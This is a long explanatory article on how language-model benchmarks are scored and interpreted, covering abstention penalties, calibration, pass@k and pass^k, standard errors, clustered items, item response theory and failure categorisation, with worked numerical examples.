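GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, with 39%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, for an index score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but led the index with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

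Jackson and colleagues call that 81% the hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right. The rate can mislead if read alone. A model with 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones has a rate of 100%, while a model with 10 right, 30 wrong and 60 abstentions has a rate of 33%, even though it makes 15 times as many errors.

Newer models do much better, and which model leads still depends on the metric. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third on the index with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and that Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest hallucination rates, 4%.

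General rankings have also begun to use these penalties, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes AA-Omniscience among the tests in the firm's overall index. Another of the firm's indexes uses the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that models with the same accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of its questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained far more often. But a model that declines about half of the questions, as GPT-5 Mini did, can be of little use.

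*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.8, but doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. It tests commercial products that look up documents before they answer, to measure how cautious they are as sold. The design is sensible for choosing a product but less fair as a test of whether a system can judge its own knowledge, because a system built for a lower threshold will lose points for answers that its designers intended it to give.

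A safety refusal is different from an admission of ignorance, and capability evaluators have to decide how to count it. Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model, and the testing firm Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. One score included the weaker model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

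A stated threshold helps only if models act on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. This increase doesn't show that the models were following the rule, which should make them abstain more as the confidence threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models also abstained on a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with the rule if their confidence stayed the same.

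Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Their decisions still barely changed with the threshold.

The models were small and the questions were short and factual, so larger models may behave differently. Moon reports that in later work by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored below a policy of always abstaining.

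A model may score low under a stated penalty because it does not know the answers, cannot tell which answers it knows, or ignores the rule. Running the same items at several thresholds helps to identify the last of these causes.

An evaluator can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question, asked it whether its answer was true, and used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability that the answer was correct. The program then kept only answers whose probability was above the threshold. It kept 46% at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, so the threshold now had an effect. But the conversion did not always work on other sets of questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less well-known subjects, the result at 0.75 was again worse than always abstaining.

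### Measuring confidence directly

A threshold reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below one value. A benchmark can instead ask for the probability that each answer is right and score that number. Let *q* be the stated probability and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = average of (*q* − *y*)² over all answers.

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for stating a confidence of *q* is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* = *p*. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

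Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, for example whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, then finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

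The two measures can disagree. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 on the six right answers, 0.2 on the four wrong ones | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The second is underconfident in its right answers and overconfident in its wrong ones, yet a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 0.5 would accept all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. Calibration error doesn't measure this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. Calibration error also depends on how the answers are binned. With one bin for all ten answers, the second model's error falls from 0.20 to 0.04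 because its underconfidence and overconfidence mostly cancel out.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it doesn't show which one is causing a poor score. It also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that gets 97% of an easy test right and always states a confidence of 0.97 scores 0.03, better than the second model, although its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

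The Brier score also has a simple connection to the abstention rule. Moon describes a version of that rule that pays 1 for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which has the same break-even point. If a model answers whenever *q* is above *t*, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

(1 + *y* − (*q* − *y*)²) / 2.

For a fixed set of answers, ranking models' confidence by Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. A designer who cares mainly about high-stakes use may prefer to score only the high thresholds.

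*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that current models lack discrimination. The paper measures discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random confidence and 1 for perfect separation. Published results on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

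In one simulation, a well-calibrated model has a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28%, and the share becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

This limits what better scoring rules can achieve, but it doesn't justify returning to plain accuracy. Setting a threshold of 0.75 means judging that avoiding one wrong answer is worth giving up three right ones. Yona and colleagues would rather have models still give answers they are unsure of and say how unsure they are. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstained leaves no category for hedged answers such as "probably 1912, but I'm not sure".

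### Partial credit on long tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, and a model succeeds at each with probability *s*, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability *s*²⁰:

| Success per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If a task has many independent steps and the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, a metric that gives credit for each step rises by 9 points, while an all-or-nothing metric can rise by 70. Real steps are rarely independent, since an agent may notice and repair a mistake, or an early error may make later steps impossible, but the pattern is similar whenever success depends on many steps.

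All-or-nothing scoring suits tasks that are worthless unless complete, such as moving a company's payroll to a new system. Partial credit suits tasks such as writing a report in which each correct fact is useful by itself, but it can overstate a model's ability. If fixing a bug is the last of 20 steps, an agent that completes only the first 19 earns 95% unless the designers give the last step more weight, for example by assigning it more points in a rubric. Repeating each task makes either score steadier but doesn't change which outcomes earn credit.

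Grading errors also compound across checks. If an answer must pass 20 independent checks, and each wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, a perfect model passes only about 82% of the time. Recording the result of every check, even when the score uses only the total, lets evaluators see whether one check causes most of the failures.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where language models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then suddenly do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If such jumps are real, developers can't predict what a larger model will do by testing smaller ones.

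Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that the probability of a correct step can rise smoothly with scale while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply, as in the table of 20 steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the same models' results with continuous metrics, most of the curves were smooth.

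They also argued that some of the jumps disappeared when models were tested on more tasks. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps completes 1.2% of 20-step tasks, so on a test of 50 tasks it has a 56% chance of completing none and scoring the same as a model that can't do any of the steps.

Later work found that some jumps in performance remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and C-Eval at successive stages of training, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three improved only after the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level.

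This is good evidence against the claim that the accuracy metric alone creates the jump, but the multiple-choice format may contribute. Some models, such as GPT-NeoX-20B, can answer many questions correctly but can't do so by choosing an option letter. A model that suddenly learns to use option letters would improve on all three metrics without learning any science.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed used for training. The results clustered into successes and failures. To check whether exact-match scoring caused this, the researchers used a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained on addition problems, so a sharp change can occur in an individual model.

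Schaeffer and colleagues' method for finding jumps may also miss some. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four increasingly large models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. This series falls below the method's cut-off for emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

All-or-nothing metrics can turn smooth improvement into a sudden rise in scores, so a jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Some jumps persist under continuous metrics and need another explanation. Continuous metrics are better for predicting the next model's results, but they are not always closer to what users care about. Someone who needs a model to complete all 20 steps of a task will find it nearly useless at 90% accuracy per step and useful at 99%, even if that accuracy improved smoothly.

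### What a point on the scale means

On most benchmarks, one point is 1% of the items, so how much ability a point represents depends on which items the designers chose. If 60 of 100 mathematics problems need the same technique, a model that learns it can gain 60 points, while a model that learns ten other techniques, each needed for one problem, gains 10. Designers can also unintentionally cluster items at one level of difficulty, and scores then rise quickly as models pass that level and slowly before and after it.

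Equal gains can also differ in practical value. A rise from 50% to 59% cuts failures by 18%, while a rise from 90% to 99% cuts them by 90%. Changing the scoring scale can alter the size of a lead even when the answers stay the same. At *t* = 0.75, B leads A by 80 points under the rule with penalties, but by only 20 (80 to 60) under the version that gives 0.75 for abstaining.

Scores on a sound benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another on that set of items. They are much weaker evidence of how close a model is to mastering a field or how fast models are improving. A model that scores 50% may not be halfway to mastery, and scores may level off over time only because the remaining items are much harder or have wrong reference answers.

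Some metrics have more natural units, such as money earned or time saved. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. An extra hour is a much bigger advance for a model with a one-hour horizon than for one with a 20-hour horizon, so people usually describe the growth in doublings. The result still depends on which tasks METR includes. For an ordinary benchmark, a more informative way to interpret a gain is to list the items that changed from fail to pass and see what they have in common.

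## Combining item scores and measuring uncertainty

Most benchmark designers combine the item scores into one number by taking the plain average. This weights each category by its share of the items, and that share may reflect only how easy the items were to collect.

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 900 algebra items and 100 geometry items:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Average over items | Average over categories |
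|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| Model B | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

A leads if every item counts equally, and B leads if every category does. Averaging over items makes sense when the mix of items matches the mix users will bring, but averaging over categories is better when the mix is an accident of how the items were collected. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, weights its 13 categories equally because one of them, histone modifications, accounts for 30 of its 100 tasks.

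Designers can also set the weights by judgement. The current version of Artificial Analysis's overall index gives 15% of the weight to 91 long office tasks and 5% to 657 software automation tasks, so one office task counts on average about 22 times as much as one automation task. A test's influence also depends on how much models' scores on it vary. If models score between 20% and 80% on one test and between 88% and 92% on another, the first will largely decide the ranking even if both have equal weight. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites the related criticism that the plain mean is sensitive to outliers and adds up gains that may not be comparable.

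The choice of weights often has little effect on model rankings. Across the 40 models in *GENEB*, the rankings by task average and by category average had a correlation of 0.988. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, tried several other weightings of its rubrics, and no model moved by more than one place.

The choice of tasks can matter more when the leading models are close. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compared five small models by redrawing the set of tasks at random 10,000 times. One model, TGTree, came first in 52% of the draws and its closest rival in 42%. Without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, TGTree's share fell to 27% and the rival's rose to 67%. Evaluators can use existing item scores to recompute a ranking under a few defensible weightings, and with each task left out in turn, without running the models again.

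### Repeated attempts

Models often give different answers to the same item on different attempts. The average success rate over several runs of each item is called pass@1, and it estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed.

Suppose a model succeeds in *c* of *n* recorded attempts at an item. To estimate both metrics, imagine drawing *k* of those attempts at random without replacement. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*,

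pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at an item and *k* = 2, the attempts form 45 possible pairs. Both attempts fail in only one pair, so pass@2 is 44/45, or 0.978. Both succeed in 28 pairs, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 0.622. The evaluator then averages each metric over all items.

The formulas with C(*n*, *k*) give unbiased estimates of pass@k and pass^k. Plugging the observed success rate of 0.8 into the formulas for independent attempts instead gives 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 for pass@2 and 0.8² = 0.64 for pass^2. On average, this method puts pass@k too low and pass^k too high, because the observed rate is uncertain and the formulas are curved.

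Pass@k fits tasks where one success is enough and a program can recognise it, such as finding a machine-checkable proof. It also fits tests of dangerous abilities, since an attacker can keep trying. Pass@k is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94%. Pass^k fits unsupervised work that has to succeed every time. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every item has a pass^5 of 59%. Artificial Analysis uses pass@1 for most of its tests but pass^5 for one in which agents analyse data.

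Average accuracy can't replace either metric, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways:

| | Accuracy | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80 of 100 items | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves each item 80% of the time | 80% | 96% | 64% |

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a company can find the 20 items that the first agent always fails and give such work to people. It can't do this for the second agent, which fails different items on different runs.

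### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of behaviour in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times on two agent benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and a cleaned version of tau-bench. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, they defined twelve metrics in four groups:

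- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness covers tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

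Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. They usually chose similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures.

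Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Their formula for outcome consistency may also contribute. For a task with success rate *p̂* over the five runs, the score is (2*p̂* − 1)², which is 1 whether an agent always succeeds or always fails, so a weak agent can score high by failing every time. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half of the time averages 0.2 instead of 0.

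The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra. It is good evidence that reliability rose less than accuracy over those two years, but weaker evidence about the best agents now. The reliability an agent needs also depends on its use. Princeton University's researchers argue that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person reviews the work but too little otherwise.

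### The standard error of an accuracy

Even a perfectly reliable model's score depends on which items happen to be in the test. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the designers drew new items of the same kind.

Let each item score be 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its average is *p*, and its variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variance of a sum of *n* independent scores is *n* times this. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the accuracy divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root:

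SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a model that scores 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or 3.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 71% to 83%. If evaluators drew many such tests and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many questions.

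With intervals this wide, many score differences on GPQA Diamond mean little. Epoch AI ran models from eight developers on the test and found no significant differences from their published scores. For example, GPT-5 scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs, with a standard error of 2.2 points, against a published 85.7%. Those runs could have revealed a large exaggeration in the published scores, but not one of two or three points.

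The formula extends to weighted averages. If category *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, accuracy *p*ⱼ and *n*ⱼ items, the variance of the weighted average is the sum of *w*ⱼ²*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ. In the algebra and geometry example, model A's standard error is 1.0 point when averaging over items and 2.5 points when averaging over categories, because the 100 geometry items then carry half the weight. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a higher weighted score does not by itself establish that a model is better.

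### More attempts or more items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from the model's randomness on each item. Repeated attempts reduce only the second part. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two parts of the variance per item are 1/12 and 1/6, and with *K* attempts per item

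variance of the score = (1/12 + 1/(6*K*)) / *n*.

Four attempts per question halve the variance, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten attempts at each of 198 questions therefore give a less precise score than one attempt at each of 1,980 questions.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the randomness. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always get an item right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. In the same example, the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts can't reduce it. Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs either. Rabanser and colleagues used it wherever they could set it, and the outcomes still varied.

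### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 items. Both solve 750, A alone solves 60, B alone solves 40, and neither solves the other 150. A scores 81% and B scores 79%.

Because models A and B took the same test, the evaluator can subtract B's score from A's on each item. The difference is +1 on 60 items, −1 on 40 and 0 on 900. Its average is 0.02 and its variance is 0.1 − 0.02², or 0.0996, so the paired standard error is √(0.0996/1,000), or 1.0 point. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.8 points, and a 2-point lead would be unremarkable. The paired standard error is smaller because the difficulty of the 900 items on which the models had the same result cancels out.

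The lead is now about two standard errors, which is borderline significant. An exact McNemar test, which *VeriContest* (2026) uses to compare models on programming problems, uses only the 100 items that exactly one model got right. If A and B were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur 5.7% of the time. This is just above the conventional 5% threshold, so the evidence for A is suggestive at best.

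Pairing and repeated attempts work especially well together. Models tend to fail the same items, so pairing removes much of the variation between items, and what remains is largely randomness that more attempts can average away. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant gap between two typical models with about 50% accuracy is 11 points without either technique, 8 points with one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both.

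An evaluator can also work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, assuming paired scores and no randomness in the models' answers. The number would rise to almost 3,900 with a single attempt per question and the randomness he assumes in another example. With 198 questions, making ten attempts at each reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

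Comparing many models on a leaderboard makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Nine models form 36 pairs, so if all nine were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce nearly two "significant" differences on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) corrected for this in a published MMLU ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

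### Items that come in clusters

The formula for the standard error assumes independent items, but benchmarks often have several questions about one passage or many variants of one problem. A model that misunderstands the passage may fail all of its questions together. Miller recommends adding the correlations within each cluster:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are scores on different items, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of items in the same cluster. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which asks 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, it nearly doubled it.

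Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only about half the time.

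A standard approximation explains most of this. With *m* items per cluster and a correlation of *ρ* between items in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.74, so the factor is 7.7, and the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The correlation is much weaker between SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

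Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, because a test built from two projects, for example, provides little information about how projects differ. When Qiu computed 95% intervals for such tests by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the true value only 53% of the time. Estimating *ρ* from earlier models' results and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly raised this to about 95%.

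### Small tests

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes averages well only when there are enough items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

The formula's failure is easiest to see at extreme scores. If a model solves all 20 items of a test, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as though the model could never fail. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the items at random and recomputes the score, doesn't help, because every redrawn test also has 20 successes.

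Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. With *z* = 1.96 and an observed accuracy of *p̂*, it runs from

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same answer, and Bayesian methods also extend to small tests with clusters or paired models.

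Miller recommends the normal formula for general use. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for tests with thousands of items, but many agent benchmarks are far smaller. One programming test in Artificial Analysis' index has 66 tasks, and even a large benchmark becomes a set of small ones when its categories are reported separately. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and works as well on large tests, so there is little reason not to use it for a single model's accuracy.

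### These items or all such items

All of these standard errors treat the items as a sample from a larger population, a choice that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all potential items similar to them.

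Suppose a model always gives the same answers and solves 152 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Its benchmark accuracy is 76.8%, with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 3.0 points because it might have done better or worse on other questions of the same kind. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a published driving theory test, where only the published questions matter. Most claims about a model's ability in science are about generalized accuracy.

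The same answers can support a clear ranking or an uncertain one, depending on how they are analysed. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU under 100 prompts. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranks overlapped and three different models could have been fourth. The second analysis is the relevant one for a user whose subject isn't in MMLU.

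Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the probability *P* that a model answers an item correctly satisfies

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *b*,

where *θ* and *b* again stand for ability and difficulty. The analysis estimates a separate ability for each model and assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. It then averages *P* over that distribution to predict accuracy on new items.

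They applied the method to 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that the accuracies on GPQA Diamond hardly changed but the intervals did. The usual formula's intervals were too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated attempts gave narrower intervals and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

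The results also show that chemistry questions were the hardest for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little connection with how hard the questions were for the models. Models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about a table of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, their success varied more from question to question, but their results on each question were more consistent across repeated attempts. A second attempt is therefore more likely to change the result on a fallacy question.

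The mixed model's extra precision depends on its assumptions about difficulty, which evaluators can partly check against the data. They have no way to check whether the items represent the wider population, because the items are not a random sample of it. If the designers kept only questions that earlier models failed, generalized accuracy refers to other questions that those models would also have failed.

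### Weighing items by difficulty

The equation above is also the simplest form of item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong reference answers. Here it is used to estimate a model's ability from whichever items the model has answered. A model that gets 60% on hard items may be more able than one that gets 80% on easy items, and the estimate of *θ* accounts for the difference in difficulty. If all models answer the same items and the items differ only in difficulty, the ranking by *θ* is the same as the ranking by accuracy. If items also differ in how sharply they separate weak models from strong ones, the method gives more weight to success on the sharper items.

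It also shows which items are worth running. Among equally sharp items, the information each provides about *θ* is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). An item that a model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units and one with a 98% chance provides about 0.02, so one well-matched item is about as informative as 13 very easy ones. An evaluator can skip most of the items that are far too easy or too hard for a model.

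*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated accuracy on the whole of MMLU from 100 selected questions, less than 1% of the total, with an average error of under 2%. Running one model on the full HELM suite could cost more than $10,000, so the saving can be large. Such shortcuts assume that items that were hard for earlier models are also hard for new ones. One method in the paper, which picks items whose results predict the results on others, can fail for a model that specialises in one field. Wang adds that a few items, however well chosen, can't give a reliable signal when a model's answers vary a lot between attempts.

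### Errors that the error bars leave out

The intervals above are all calculated as if the recorded scores were correct. Suppose again that a model is right on 95% of 1,000 items but 10% of the reference answers are wrong, so it scores 85.5%. The standard error is 1.1 points and the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 88%, well below the model's true accuracy of 95%. With 100,000 items and the same rate of wrong reference answers, the interval would shrink to 0.2 points either side of 85.5%, making the wrong score look more certain.

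Pairing doesn't solve this. If a grader rejects more of A's correct answers than B's because of their layout, the resulting gap is an error, and adding items makes it more statistically significant. Grading errors also distort measures of confidence. When Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 faulty tau-bench tasks, nearly all agents' predictability scores improved, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

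An evaluator can bound this kind of error without knowing which items are faulty. Correcting one item changes at most one result, so if an audit suggests that no more than 5% of the items are misgraded, the corrected accuracy on the same items is within 5 points of the measured accuracy. That range would be nearly as wide as the 95% interval for sampling error on GPQA Diamond. On a test of 10,000 items, it would be at least five times as wide as the sampling interval, and checking the items and the grader would do far more to make the score accurate than adding new items.

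## Reading transcripts to find out why models fail

To find out why a model fails, evaluators identify the kinds of item it does badly on, then read its transcripts for those items. A confidence interval can't explain the failures, because it only shows how much the score might change with new items.

### Breaking scores down by tag

The easiest analysis needs no transcripts. Designers tag each item by type and, after the run, compute the accuracy for each tag. *The Ideal Benchmark* also suggests filtering by single words in the questions, which can reveal patterns that nobody thought to tag.

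ARO, the older test of spatial understanding, shows how much a breakdown can reveal. For its section on relations, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, made 23,937 items, each with an image and two captions that swap the objects, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The model picks a caption, so random guessing scores 50%. The relation serves as the tag, and there are 48 of them. These are the results of four models of the time on four relations:

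| Relation | Items | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | Flava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1,684 | 52% | 76% | 86% | 12% |
| under | 132 | 64% | 73% | 86% | 27% |
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49% | 51% | 52% | 50% |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49% | 49% | 52% | 51% |

BLIP and X-VLM did well on "on" and "under" but were at chance on left and right, where both captions are equally plausible. They may have been choosing the likelier caption while relying little on the image. The other two models don't fit this account. CLIP was also close to chance on "on", and Flava chose the wrong caption 88% of the time, far more often than it would have by guessing.

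Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained a version of CLIP to reject captions with scrambled word order. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 86% for "on" but stayed at 50% for "left" and "right". We would expect this if the training mostly taught the model which captions sound right. According to *The Ideal Benchmark*, newer reasoning models understand spatial relations, so the result is now of historical interest.

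BLIP's average accuracy on spatial relations is 66% if each relation counts equally but only about 55% if each item does, because left and right make up 77% of the spatial items.

Scores on tags with few items are imprecise. "Beneath" has ten items, and BLIP's 70% on them has a Wilson interval from 40% to 89%. With 48 tags, a few will look unusually hard by chance. A low score on a tag is a good reason to read its items, but it doesn't by itself show that the tag is hard for the model.

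### Grouping failures into categories

Failure categories describe what went wrong in the attempts, unlike tags, which describe the items. Evaluators usually create these categories by reading a batch of failures, noting the decisive mistake in each, and grouping similar notes.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, did this for a corrected version of CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing scientific papers. They ran three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each with three of four scaffolds. The 390 attempts included 56 failures, which they sorted with the help of another model:

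| Cause | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Ran out of time on repeated fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Could not install required software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ran out of time on slow programs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
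| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
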